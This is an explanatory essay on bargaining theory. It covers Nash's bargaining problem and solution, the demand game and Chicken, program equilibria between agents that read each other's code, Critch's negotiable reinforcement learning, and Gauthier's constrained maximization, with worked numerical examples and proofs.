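# Bargaining between decision-theoretic agents: which outcome to aim for and how to reach it

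## What a bargaining problem is and why capable agents can fail to solve one

In game theory, a bargaining problem is a situation in which two or more agents can all gain by agreeing but prefer different agreements. A buyer and a seller face one when both would profit from any price between 100 and 200 dollars. So do two states that would each rather divide a territory than fight over it. The modern theory starts from John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), which describes two individuals who can collaborate to their mutual benefit in more than one way. Because several agreements would benefit both, each can hold out for the one it likes best, and if both do, they may end up with nothing.

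An agent in this position needs to know which agreement to aim for and how to reach it when the other agent may be aiming for a different one. Nash's bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled, and fully informed about each other's preferences. Even they can fail, and a small numerical example shows why.

### Utilities, the feasible set and the pie

Nash measures what an agent gets in *utility*, a number that represents its preferences. The agent prefers A to B exactly when A has the higher utility, and a gamble that yields A with probability p and B otherwise has utility p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(B). If a function u satisfies these conditions, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b. The unit and the zero are therefore arbitrary, like those of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, so we can't tell from the numbers alone whether an outcome is better for one agent than for another.

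Now let two agents divide a pie of size 1. Agent 1 gets a share x and values it at x. Agent 2 gets the rest and values it at √(1 − x). If they reach no deal, both get zero. The square root makes agent 2 risk-averse. It values a quarter of the pie for certain at √0.25 = 0.5, the same as a coin toss for the whole pie. Agent 1 values that toss the same as half the pie for certain. Doubling all of agent 2's utilities would not change any of these choices.

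Formally, a bargaining problem consists of a *feasible set* and a *disagreement point*. The feasible set contains all the utility pairs the agents can reach together, including by lottery. The disagreement point is the pair they get if they do not agree. For the pie, the feasible set consists of all pairs (u₁, u₂) with neither number below zero and u₁ + u₂² ≤ 1, and the disagreement point is (0, 0). Including lotteries makes the feasible set convex, because the agents can reach every point on the straight line between any two feasible pairs by randomizing between them.

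An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* if no feasible outcome is better for one agent and at least as good for the other. Tossing a coin for the whole pie gives utilities (0.5, 0.5), which is not Pareto-optimal. Guaranteeing agent 1 three quarters of the pie and agent 2 one quarter gives (0.75, 0.5), which is better for agent 1 and equally good for agent 2. Switching from the coin toss to this split is a *Pareto improvement*. The Pareto-optimal outcomes are the splits that hand out the whole pie without a lottery. They form the *Pareto frontier*, the curve u₁ + u₂² = 1.

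An outcome is *individually rational* if each agent gets at least its disagreement utility. Every split of the pie qualifies, even one that gives an agent almost nothing. So an agent who requires only Pareto optimality and individual rationality rules out no point on the curve.

A *bargaining solution* is a rule that picks one outcome for each bargaining problem. Nash used the term to mean the amount of satisfaction each individual should expect to get from the situation. If both agents expected the same outcome, they could agree to it.

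### The demand game and Chicken

Suppose the agents have no such rule in common. Nash also studied negotiation itself as a game, an approach he announced in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950). *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) describes the simplest version, the Nash demand game. Both agents make a take-it-or-leave-it demand at the same time. Each gets what it asked for if the demands are compatible; otherwise, both get their disagreement utilities.

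Suppose each agent claims a share of the pie, and both get nothing if the claims add up to more than 1. If agent 1 claims 0.7 and agent 2 claims 0.3, neither can do better by changing only its own claim, because claiming more would leave it with nothing and claiming less would get it less. The pair is therefore a Nash equilibrium. The same reasoning applies to every pair of claims that adds up to exactly 1. Both agents claiming the whole pie is also an equilibrium, even though both get nothing, because neither can gain by lowering its claim while the other still claims everything. Nash narrowed down the equilibria by making the agents slightly unsure exactly which pairs of claims are feasible, which leads to the Nash bargaining solution.

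Without such an addition, each agent has to guess what the other will claim. Suppose each thinks the other will claim either 0.4 or 0.6. An agent that claims 0.4 is certain to get it, while an agent that claims 0.6 gets it only if the other claims 0.4, and otherwise gets nothing. Agent 1 does better to claim 0.6 if it thinks the probability that agent 2 will claim 0.4 is above 0.4/0.6, or about 67%. Agent 2 is averse to risk, so its threshold is higher, at √0.4/√0.6, or about 82%. If both agents are above their thresholds, both claim 0.6 and get nothing, even though neither has miscalculated.

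In some models, time to talk helps agents reach agreement. In the best-known one, the agents take turns making offers and lose something if they delay. Under fairly general conditions, it has a single equilibrium, in which they agree at once. But this result depends on the model's details. Binmore and colleagues point out that if the agents are patient enough and can divide a dollar only into whole cents, any division is again an equilibrium, though they think this case is the less usual one. If each round instead costs both agents the same small fixed amount, there are many equilibria, and in some of them the agents refuse offers before they settle. Binmore and colleagues question whether fully informed rational players must reach a Pareto-optimal outcome, even when bargaining costs are negligible.

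The game of Chicken has the same structure with only two actions. Two drivers race toward each other, and each can Dare (drive on) or Swerve. The payoffs below, with the row agent's first, come from *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026).

| | Dare | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

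An agent should Dare if it expects the other to Swerve, and Swerve if it expects the other to Dare. This gives two equilibria in which one agent always Dares and the other always Swerves, with a different winner in each. In a third equilibrium, each agent Dares with probability 1/6. This equilibrium is symmetric, but each agent's expected payoff is only about 2.67, and one encounter in 36 ends in a crash.

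The agents could agree beforehand to toss a coin for who Swerves, which would give each an expected payoff of 3. But as Sauerberg and Oesterheld observe, an agent judges such an offer against what it expects to happen otherwise. If each expects to Dare while the other Swerves, each expects 5 and rejects the coin toss, and no feasible outcome gives 5 to both. Asking the agents what they expect helps little, because each has a reason to say it expects to win, whatever it believes.

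### What binding commitments can and cannot do

Economists usually explain failed bargains differently. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information or Reputation* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives private information as a leading explanation for strikes, lawsuits, wars and other costly delays. If I do not know the least you would accept, I may offer too little, and you may refuse even an acceptable offer in the hope of a better one. The AI Safety Book adds two causes. The parties may be unable to bind themselves to a settlement that one of them will later want to break, or they may be fighting over something they cannot split.

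All three problems have a remedy, at least in theory. Agents can hold a lottery for a thing they cannot split. They can overcome distrust with a *commitment*, a binding choice of future behaviour that may depend on what others commit to. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* shows that commitments can also help with secrets, if an agent can commit to revealing what it knows only to a counterpart that has made a suitable commitment in return. The equilibria then include every feasible outcome that is individually rational given each agent's private knowledge, including the efficient ones. If agents can make such commitments and still fail to reach an efficient outcome, the cause must be something other than secrecy or distrust.

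The simplest setting for the question is a *program game*, in which each agent submits a computer program that reads the other agent's program and then chooses an action. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) suggests that such games could model dealings between AI agents, between smart contracts, and in some cases between people who make commitments conditional on each other's.

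The standard demonstration uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each agent can cooperate or defect. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) uses the traditional payoffs: 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for a lone defector while the other agent gets 0. Defecting gives an agent a higher payoff whatever the other does, so in the ordinary one-shot game both defect. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) has each agent submit a program that cooperates if the other agent's program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both agents submit this program, they cooperate and get 3 each. If one agent submits anything else, the programs differ, so the other agent's program defects and the deviator gets at most 1. Neither agent gains by deviating, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though the game is played only once.

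The program compares texts and does not try to predict what the other program will do. This avoids a problem that *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) illustrates with two shops that each advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by 50 dollars. No pair of prices makes both advertisements true. A commitment that responds to the other's commitment, and not to the behaviour that results from it, always has a definite outcome. But comparing texts is brittle, because two agents who write the same idea in different words defect against each other.

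Tennenholtz's construction works far beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma. For a chosen target outcome, each agent submits a program that plays its part in that outcome if all the submitted programs match. Otherwise, the program plays whatever holds the deviator to its *minimax* payoff, the lowest payoff the others can force on it, which serves here as the disagreement utility. No agent gains by deviating as long as the target gives it at least its minimax payoff. Any feasible outcome that is individually rational in this sense is therefore an equilibrium, a result known as the *folk theorem* for program games.

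The programs in Tennenholtz's version randomize independently, so their equilibria miss some outcomes that a shared coin would allow. Kalai and colleagues give a game in which both agents get 2 if both fight, a lone fighter gets 10 and the other 0, and both get 0 if both give way. If a shared coin decides who fights, each can expect 5. With separate coins, the highest equal payoff they can expect is 3.125 each, when each fights with probability 5/8. For two agents, Kalai and colleagues remove this limit with jointly controlled lotteries, so that the equilibria cover the whole individually rational part of the feasible set.

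Transparency makes many agreements possible to keep, which is very good for cooperation, but it does little to settle which one the agents should make. In Chicken, an agent can always secure 1 by Swerving, so its minimax payoff is 1. Every point on the frontier, from (5, 1) through (3, 3) to (1, 5), gives both agents at least that much and is an equilibrium of the program game. When the agents divide the pie, every split is also an equilibrium.

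### Two programs that both insist

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) shows how bargaining can fail even between agents whose programs read each other perfectly. In its Scheduling Game, two people have their AI assistants choose a meeting time, and they meet only if both assistants pick the same slot.

| What the assistants pick | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets |
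|---|---|---|
| both pick Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| both pick Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| both pick Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| two different slots | 0 | 0 |

Agent 1 likes Slot 1 best and agent 2 likes Slot 2 best, but either would take any slot over no meeting. Suppose agent 1 thinks agent 2 will probably submit a flexible program: pick Slot 1 if the other program is "always Slot 1", and pick Slot 2 otherwise. This is a sensible expectation, because such a program gets agent 2 its favourite slot against anyone willing to give way and avoids a clash with anyone who isn't. The other possibility agent 1 considers is that agent 2 submits "always Slot 2". Agent 1's payoffs are then as follows.

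| Agent 1 submits | against the flexible program | against "always Slot 2" |
|---|---|---|
| "always Slot 1" | 3 | 0 |
| "always Slot 2" | 1 | 1 |
| Slot 2 if the other reads "always Slot 2", otherwise Slot 1 | 0 | 1 |

Agent 1 would prefer a program that gets 3 in the first column and 1 in the second, but none exists. The flexible program gives way only to the exact text "always Slot 1", and a program with that text must also choose Slot 1 against "always Slot 2". So agent 1 can get the flexible program to concede only by giving up its own ability to concede. "Always Slot 1" is its best choice if it puts the chance of facing the flexible program above one third.

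Agent 2 reasons in the same way with the slots exchanged and submits "always Slot 2". The programs read each other accurately but pick different slots, so the agents don't meet. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this *miscoordination*, meaning that each agent plays its part in some efficient equilibrium, but not in the same one. Here "always Slot 1" against agent 2's flexible program is an equilibrium, and so is "always Slot 2" against agent 1's flexible program. Each agent submitted its inflexible program in the hope of reaching the equilibrium it preferred.

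Both agents held false beliefs, since each expected a flexible program and neither faced one. DiGiovanni and colleagues require only that each program be best given its owner's beliefs, and they grant that this standard is weaker than Nash equilibrium. But nothing would have corrected the agents' beliefs in time, because they submit their programs simultaneously and the programs are read only afterward. An agent could try to commit first and let the other see its commitment, but the other agent has the same idea, so both end up racing to commit first. DiGiovanni and colleagues propose that the programs renegotiate whenever their first choices would clash.

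### Causal, evidential and updateless agents

Unlike a submitted program, an agent that decides as it goes along can reconsider. What it then does depends on its decision theory, the principle by which it ranks its options.

*Causal decision theory* ranks acts by what they would bring about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates it with a Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins, who know that they think alike but cannot communicate. Neither twin's choice affects the other's, so a causal agent defects.

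*Evidential decision theory* ranks acts by how well the agent can expect things to go given that it performs them, whether or not the act causes the outcome. For a twin, cooperating is strong evidence that the other twin cooperates too, so an evidential agent cooperates. In Chicken against its twin, it would compare the −9 from neither swerving with the 3 from both swerving, and choose Swerve.

Under *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed, an agent follows the policy that looked best before it received its information, even if another act now looks better. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, gives the example of Alice, who has said she will hunt Bob down if he steals from her. Once Bob has stolen something trivial, revenge would only leave her worse off, so a causal agent would let it go. An updateless agent would still take revenge, provided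 that people rarely steal from those who do so.

An updateless agent thus behaves as if it had already made every commitment it would have wanted to make, without needing a program or contract. It will reject 0.4 of the pie if a policy of rejecting such offers looked likely to bring it better offers overall. Two such agents can also fail to agree, as "always Slot 1" and "always Slot 2" did, because each follows the policy that looked best on its own prior beliefs.

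## Why aim for a Pareto-optimal outcome, and when a gain over disagreement is enough

Suppose two agents replace a coin toss for the whole pie with a guarantee that agent 1 gets three quarters of it. Neither has a reason to object, since agent 1 gains and agent 2 loses nothing. The same argument applies to every outcome short of the Pareto frontier. The agents can see that they should switch without caring about each other or agreeing on what is fair.

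Sometimes both agents lose a lot by not switching to an outcome that is better for both. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* describes a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, the agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other agent gets 0. Defecting throughout gives them (8, 8), and cooperating throughout gives them (12, 12). If they can read each other's source code and so make binding agreements, but still end up at (8, 8), each gets 4 less than it would from mutual cooperation and gains nothing in return.

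This argument assumes that the agents know the feasible set, lose nothing by negotiating, and can bind themselves to keep an agreement. If one of these assumptions fails, a smaller gain over disagreement may be the better choice. Suppose the two people in the Scheduling Game have settled on Slot 3, which gives each of them 1. A coin toss between Slot 1 and Slot 2 would give each an expected 2. But if a quarrel could leave them with no meeting, reopening the discussion is worthwhile only when the chance of that is below one half. If they can keep Slot 3 as a fallback while they talk, they risk only their time.

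The argument also leaves open which Pareto-optimal outcome to choose, and some are very bad for one agent. David Gauthier (1983), in *The Incompleat Egoist*, points out that every outcome of the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma except mutual defection is Pareto-optimal. That includes the outcome in which one agent cooperates and the other defects, which is worse for the cooperator than mutual defection. So Pareto optimality does not guarantee individual rationality, and an agent has to require both.

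### Reading weights off the frontier

The feasible set is convex because it includes lotteries. Therefore, every Pareto-optimal outcome maximizes w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ over the feasible set for some nonnegative *weights* w₁ and w₂, at least one of which is positive.

To see why, plot the outcome as a point on a graph, with agent 1's utility on the horizontal axis and agent 2's on the vertical axis. All the points above and to the right of it would be better for both agents, so none of them is feasible. That region is convex and so is the feasible set, which means that we can draw a straight line through the point with the feasible set on one side and the better region on the other. The line can't slope upward, since it would then cut into the better region. Along a line that slopes downward, some weighted sum of the two utilities is constant, and the sum is smaller on the side where the feasible set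 lies. (If the line is horizontal or vertical, one of the weights is zero.)

The slope of the frontier gives the ratio of the weights. At the even split of the pie, agent 1 gets 0.5 and agent 2 gets √0.5, or about 0.71. The frontier is u₁ = 1 − u₂², so near this point each extra unit of utility for agent 2 reduces agent 1's utility by about 2 × 0.71 = 1.41 units. A small step along the frontier leaves the weighted sum unchanged only if agent 2's weight is 1.41 times agent 1's. With weights of 1 and 1.41, the even split has a weighted sum of 1.5. Giving agent 1 three quarters of the pie lowers the sum to 1.46, and one quarter lowers it to 1.47.

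Agent 2's larger weight does not mean that the even split favours agent 2. Doubling all of agent 2's utilities would halve its weight at the same split, to about 0.71, without changing how much pie anyone gets.

If agents cannot randomize, a Pareto-optimal outcome may not maximize any weighted sum of their utilities. Suppose the only possible outcomes are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). Then (4, 4) is Pareto-optimal, but giving 10 to the agent with the larger weight, or to either agent if the weights are equal, always yields a higher weighted sum. If the agents can toss a coin between (10, 0) and (0, 10), they each get 5 in expectation, so (4, 4) is no longer Pareto-optimal.

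Agents could therefore bargain over weights instead of outcomes. As long as both weights are positive, any outcome that maximizes the weighted sum is Pareto-optimal. But the agents would still disagree, since each would want a large weight for itself. Even if they agreed on weights, more than one outcome may maximize the sum. In Chicken, the frontier is a straight line from (5, 1) to (1, 5), and every point on it has a sum of 6, so equal weights don't single out any of them. Any unequal weights select one of the two ends.

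### When the parties expect different things

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows that a machine built to act for two parties can miss the Pareto frontier if they fix the weight on each party's utility before it starts and they disagree about what will happen.

In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. The robot's camera will show the cake with either a red or a green tint. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance of red, and Bob thinks there is a 90% chance of green. They could tell the robot to give Alice the whole cake if it sees red and Bob the whole cake if it sees green. Each would then expect 0.9 × 30 = 27 by their own estimate, so both prefer this bet to an equal split, which gives each of them 20.

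With fixed weights, the robot would never carry out this bet. If the weights are roughly equal, it shares the cake whatever the colour. If one weight is more than twice the other, it gives that party everything whatever the colour. To reach the frontier, the robot has to adjust the weights to what it sees. After observations o, it should maximize

w₁ · P₁(o) · E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂ · P₂(o) · E₂[U₂ | o],

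where P₁(o) is the probability that party 1's beliefs gave to those observations in view of what the machine did, and E₁[U₁ | o] is what party 1 would now expect to get. Each party's weight thus grows or shrinks according to how well its beliefs predicted events.

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the robot sees red, the weights become 9 to 1 in Alice's favour. Giving her the whole cake then scores 9 × 30 = 270, against 9 × 20 + 20 = 200 for sharing it. If Alice had given red a probability of only 60% and Bob 40%, the weights would be 1.5 to 1, and sharing would score higher, at 50 against 45. Both would also prefer to share, because a bet that each thinks they have a 60% chance of winning is worth only 18 to them, less than the 20 each gets from sharing.

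Critch proves the general result with an imaginary coin that lands on side 1 with probability w₁ and on side 2 with probability w₂. The side it lands on determines which party's beliefs about the world are true and whose utility counts. The best policy for this imaginary world maximizes the original weighted sum of the two parties' expected utilities, so it is Pareto-optimal. A machine that follows this policy treats everything it observes as evidence about how the coin landed. If the parties have the same beliefs, no observation is evidence for either side, so the weights stay fixed.

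Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small agent of this kind and placed it in a grid world. One party wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always worked. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move had a 20% chance of failing. In a world where moves always work, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned toward goal 1 after eight successful moves. The second party's beliefs gave those eight successes a probability of about 17%, so the first party's relative weight had grown about sixfold by then. In a world where moves can fail, the agent's first move failed, which the first party had thought impossible. That party's weight immediately dropped to zero, and the agent went to goal 2.

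Desai and colleagues also estimated what the losing party expected to get as the agent moved. In the first run, the second party's expectations stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. They point out that a party in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation. The policy was good for both parties when they agreed to it, but they need a binding commitment to keep it in place once one of them is losing.

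It is also doubtful that such a bet benefits both. Sharing the cake gives Alice and Bob 40 between them, while the bet gives 30, all to one person. Whatever the true chance of red, their expected utilities from the bet add up to 30, so they can't both be above 20. Alice and Bob both prefer the bet only because at least one of them is wrong about that chance. If they talked and agreed on an estimate, at least one of them would want to call off the bet.

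Critch rules this out by assuming that each party already knows what the other believes and doesn't want to change its mind. Critch calls this assumption critical, and it is demanding. If Bob has seen things that Alice hasn't, Alice should treat his confidence as evidence. Critch suggests that she might even accept a smaller weight in return for his information. Parties who still disagree after sharing information can each reasonably accept the bet, given their own beliefs. But the case for the bet is weaker than the case for dividing a pie instead of tossing a coin for it, because the gain from dividing the pie doesn't depend on anyone being wrong.

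### Asking only for a gain over disagreement

An agent that finds the Pareto frontier too hard to locate might instead accept any outcome that gives both sides more than disagreement. Pareto optimality is one of the four conditions from which Nash derived his bargaining solution. In *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, Roth (1977) proved that the same solution follows if we replace Pareto optimality with the condition that each agent get strictly more than its disagreement utility.

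The proof uses two of Nash's other conditions. *Scale invariance* requires that the chosen outcome not change when we measure an agent's utility in different units. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires that the rule still choose the same outcome when some of the other outcomes become unavailable.

Suppose a rule picks the coin toss for the pie, with utilities (0.5, 0.5), although (0.75, 0.5) is feasible. If we multiply all of agent 1's utilities by 2/3, the feasible set shrinks and the better outcome now has utilities (0.5, 0.5). That pair is therefore still feasible, and independence requires the rule to pick it again. But we have only changed agent 1's units, so scale invariance requires the rule to pick the coin toss, which now has utilities of about (0.33, 0.5). The rule can't pick both, so it violates one of the conditions.

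The same trick works for any outcome z that falls short of the frontier. We choose a feasible outcome t that is better for one agent and no worse for the other, then shrink the agents' utilities by the factors z₁/t₁ and z₂/t₂, which moves t onto z. (Roth first adds every outcome that is worse than a feasible one but no worse than disagreement, so that the shrunken set lies inside the original.) The gain over disagreement has to be strict because shrinking a utility of zero leaves it at zero. A rule that always picks the disagreement point satisfies both conditions but never reaches the frontier.

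Roth's theorem is about rules that cover every bargaining problem. It doesn't show that a deal is Pareto-optimal whenever both sides gain from it, and the coin toss for the pie is a counterexample. It also doesn't show that agents who are content with any gain will reach the frontier. For example, a rule could find a Pareto-optimal outcome that is better for both agents than disagreement, and then give each agent half of its gain. Both agents always gain, and the rule can be scale-invariant. It fails only on independence, because if we remove every outcome that gives either agent more than its halved gain, the rule halves the gains again. Someone who thinks a reasonable rule may violate independence can therefore require that both sides strictly gain without requiring Pareto optimality.

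Given Nash's other three conditions, a very weak extra condition is enough to ensure a Pareto-optimal outcome. *Weakest collective rationality and the Nash bargaining solution* (Anbarci and Sun, 2011) derives Nash's solution using a condition even weaker than Roth's. *Individual rationality and bargaining* (Diskin and Felsenthal, 2007) requires more than a gain over disagreement. It argues that it is not individually rational for an agent to accept less than its lowest payoff among the Pareto-optimal agreements. In the Scheduling Game, that minimum is 1 for each agent, while disagreement gives each 0. When the agents divide the pie, the minimum is 0, the same as the disagreement payoff, so the higher standard rules out nothing new.

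### Gauthier's constrained maximizers

So far the agents have been able to bind themselves. Gauthier asks whether rational agents can reach a Pareto-optimal outcome without contracts or an enforcer. In one of his examples, two players each show heads or tails. They get $2 each if both show heads and $1 each if both show tails. If they differ, the player who shows tails gets $3 and the other loses $3. Showing tails is better whatever the other player does, so two players who each maximize their own payoff get $1 each.

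Gauthier does not think it is enough to point out that both would be better off with heads. He gives the example of ten people who can each pay $5 for a unit of a public good that is worth $1 to each of them. If all ten pay, each comes out $5 ahead. But each person gets back only $1 from their own contribution, so they lose $4 by paying, whatever the others do. Each can reply that the others' choices are to blame for the bad result, and that their own choice was the best available.

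His answer is that an agent's way of choosing affects the situations it finds itself in. Consider a conditional cooperator, who shows heads if she expects the other player to show heads, and tails otherwise. If two conditional cooperators can read each other's intentions, both show heads and get $2. If they can read an egoist's intentions equally well, they show tails against him and he gets only $1. An egoist who could choose his own disposition would therefore choose to become a conditional cooperator. Gauthier calls this choice "the egoist's last act as an egoist". The argument does not rely on reputation and applies even to people who will play only once.

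Gauthier later named such an agent a *constrained maximizer*. It seeks as much as possible for itself, but keeps mutually beneficial agreements even when it would gain more by breaking them. *Buridan and the Circumstances of Justice* (MacIntosh 1992) gives three conditions for this cooperation: all agents must do at least as well by cooperating as they would if all defected, the agent's own share must be fair by Gauthier's rule of division, and it must expect enough cooperation from the others to be better off.

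But an agent might do better still by pretending to be a cooperator and then showing tails. Gauthier grants that pretending is sometimes rational, though he argues that it may fail if others are good at detecting it, or may be too great a psychological strain. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, concludes that Gauthier has shown constrained maximization to be better only if the players can identify one another's dispositions accurately enough.

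How accurate they need to be depends on the payoffs. In the game above, suppose that two conditional cooperators recognize each other with probability p and otherwise both show tails, and that an egoist passes for a cooperator with probability q. Against a cooperator, another cooperator expects 1 + p dollars and an egoist expects 1 + 2q. So even if everyone else is a conditional cooperator, being one earns more only if p is more than twice q. When there are egoists, cooperators also lose money to the ones they fail to detect. With p at 90% and q at 10%, cooperators do better than egoists only if cooperators make up more than about 36% of the population.

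When Gauthier compares dispositions, he has each agent choose its own while treating everyone else's as fixed. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that this at best covers a single rational agent entering a population of simple rule-followers. If the others are rational too, they will choose their dispositions in response to what they expect of the newcomer.

Even a visible intention may not be enough, because an agent that is free to reconsider can sincerely intend to cooperate and then defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry raises the question of why a player should expect the other to carry out an intention if ignoring it would benefit the other player. According to the entry, conditional strategies are more convincing if we think of them as programs that fix what an agent will do. Peter Danielson wrote a program that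 approximates constrained maximization. It cooperates with copies of itself and with programs that always cooperate, and it defects against programs that always defect. But Danielson also wrote a second program that does equally well against copies of the first program and against unconditional defectors, and does better against unconditional cooperators by exploiting them. A self-interested agent therefore has reason to prefer the second program.

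Constrained maximizers also need to know which agreement to carry out. MacIntosh considers two agents who get nothing unless they choose the same option. One option gives them 3 and 2, and the other gives them 2 and 3. As in the Scheduling Game, both race to commit first, and they fail to match. A shared lottery would solve the problem, but without one, two agents who are sincerely disposed to cooperate may still get nothing.

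Gauthier first defended constrained maximization by showing that a maximizer would choose it. In *Achieving Pareto-Optimality* (2013), he goes further and argues that rational agents cooperate to bring about an agreed Pareto-optimal outcome instead of looking for their best reply to one another. Hurley, in *Rational Deliberation*, a review of Gauthier's selected writings, describes this as a change from maximizing to optimizing. Gauthier now found it implausible that an interaction could be fully rational if some people could have gained more without making anyone else worse off.

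This account of what agents should try to achieve together is appealing, but it doesn't change the payoffs. An agent that shows heads because rationality requires it still loses $3 if the other player shows tails. If it can't tell what the other player will do, it needs a reason to expect heads, and the fact that heads would be better for both isn't one. Tennenholtz's construction shows that ordinary maximizers can already reach the frontier if they can read each other's programs. So agents who can bind themselves don't need Gauthier's new conception of rationality to cooperate, and adopting it is risky for agents who can neither bind themselves nor read each other.

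### Why an agent should refuse some Pareto-optimal deals

Aiming for the frontier can also make an agent exploitable if it will accept any point on it. In Yudkowsky's four-round Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose the other agent offers to cooperate in three rounds and defect in one, provided that you cooperate in all four. This deal gives you 9 and the other agent 14. It is Pareto-optimal and better for you than the 8 you would get from mutual defection. But if the other agent can see from your source code that you would accept, it has no reason to offer you the 12 you would get from full mutual cooperation. By also defecting in a second round with some probability, it could push your expected payoff down to just above 8 and raise its own to almost 14.7.

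Yudkowsky concludes that a rational agent should refuse the deal. Refusing loses you 1 if the other agent won't change its offer, since you get 8 instead of 9, but gains you 3 if the other agent foresees the refusal and offers 12. If those are the only two possibilities, a policy of refusing does better on average as long as more than a quarter of the agents you meet would respond with the better offer. An agent that reconsiders after receiving the offer will want to take the 9, so it needs a commitment or an updateless decision theory to keep refusing.

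If both agents refuse, they may end up with no deal, unless they can refuse in a way that still allows partial cooperation. Each agent also needs a view of its fair share to decide which offers are bad enough to refuse, and Pareto optimality doesn't provide one.

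## The Nash solution

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash proposed a rule that gives each agent a definite share in any bargaining problem. He listed conditions that an agreement between rational, equally skilled agents should meet and proved, without modeling offers and refusals, that only this rule meets them all. Economists later showed that several models of haggling lead to the same rule.

### Four axioms and one rule

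Write f(S, D) for the outcome that a rule picks when the feasible set is S and the disagreement point is D = (D₁, D₂). Nash's conditions, or *axioms*, are usually given as these four:

- *Pareto optimality*: the rule never picks an outcome a if S contains some b with b₁ > a₁ and b₂ > a₂.
- *Symmetry*: if D₁ = D₂, and S contains (b, a) whenever it contains (a, b), then f₁(S, D) = f₂(S, D).
- *Scale invariance*: if we replace each utility uᵢ with αᵢuᵢ + βᵢ, where αᵢ is positive, the chosen utilities change in the same way, so the agents carry out the same agreement as before.
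- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: if S lies inside T and contains f(T, D), then f(S, D) = f(T, D).

Nash listed only three of these as assumptions about the solution. Scale invariance followed from his measure of utility, which has no natural unit or zero. He took symmetry to express equal bargaining skill. To defend independence, he imagined two agents who would agree on a certain outcome if everything in T were feasible. If S contains that outcome, they should be willing to promise not to pursue anything outside S. The promise makes S their feasible set, so they should choose the same outcome from S.

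The one rule that satisfies all four axioms picks the individually rational outcome that maximizes

(u₁ − D₁)(u₂ − D₂),

the product of the agents' gains over disagreement. Economists call this the *Nash product*.

This rule satisfies the axioms. If both agents can gain more, the product can rise, so the rule always picks an outcome on the frontier. Changing an agent's unit multiplies every product by the same number, and changing its zero has no effect on its gains, so neither affects the choice. Removing outcomes that weren't chosen doesn't affect it either. Two different outcomes can't tie for the largest product, because the point halfway between them would have a larger one. For example, gains of (0.5, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.5) both have a product of 0.40, but (0.65, 0.65) has a product of about 0.42. In a symmetric problem, the chosen outcome must therefore give both agents the same gain.

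It is harder to show that no other rule satisfies the axioms. For any rule that does and any bargaining problem, scale invariance means we can set both disagreement utilities to zero and choose units in which the outcome with the largest product of utilities is (1, 1).

In these units, the utilities of a feasible outcome never add up to more than 2. Suppose (1.5, 0.7) were feasible. Because the feasible set is convex, the agents could also reach (1.05, 0.97), a tenth of the way from (1, 1) to (1.5, 0.7). The product there is about 1.02, but we assumed that no feasible outcome has a product above 1. The same argument excludes every other pair with a sum above 2, because a step from (1, 1) that changes the utilities by e₁ and e₂ changes the product by e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂. If e₁ + e₂ is positive, a small enough step in that direction raises the product.

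The whole feasible set therefore lies on or below the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. We can enclose it in a large square that has one side on this line and is symmetric between the agents. If the agents could reach every point in the square, symmetry would require the rule to give them equal utilities, and Pareto optimality would require it to pick (1, 1). Removing the points that the agents can't reach leaves (1, 1) available, so independence requires the rule to pick it again. In the original units, this is the outcome with the largest Nash product.

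### Why the more risk-averse agent gets less

If the agents fail to agree on how to divide the pie, both get zero utility, so the Nash product is x√(1 − x). It is largest where its square, x²(1 − x), is largest. The derivative of the square is 2x − 3x², which is zero at x = 2/3. Agent 1 therefore gets two thirds of the pie and agent 2 gets one third, with utilities of about 0.67 and 0.58.

Agent 2 gets less because moving some of the pie from an even split to agent 1 raises the product of their utilities. Moving 1% of the pie raises agent 1's utility by 2%, from 0.50 to 0.51, but lowers agent 2's by only about 1%, because its square-root utility changes half as fast, in proportion, as its share. The product stops rising when agent 1 has two thirds, since moving another 1% of the pie would then change both utilities by about 1.5%. The Nash solution gives a risk-averse agent less because such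 an agent gains relatively little from a larger share compared with having some share for certain.

This is easier to defend as a prediction than as a standard of fairness. If agent 2 is risk-averse because it is poor, its poverty reduces its share. Agent 2 also has a reason to hide its preferences, because it would get half the pie if it could pass for an agent with linear utility. Nash's assumption of full information rules this out.

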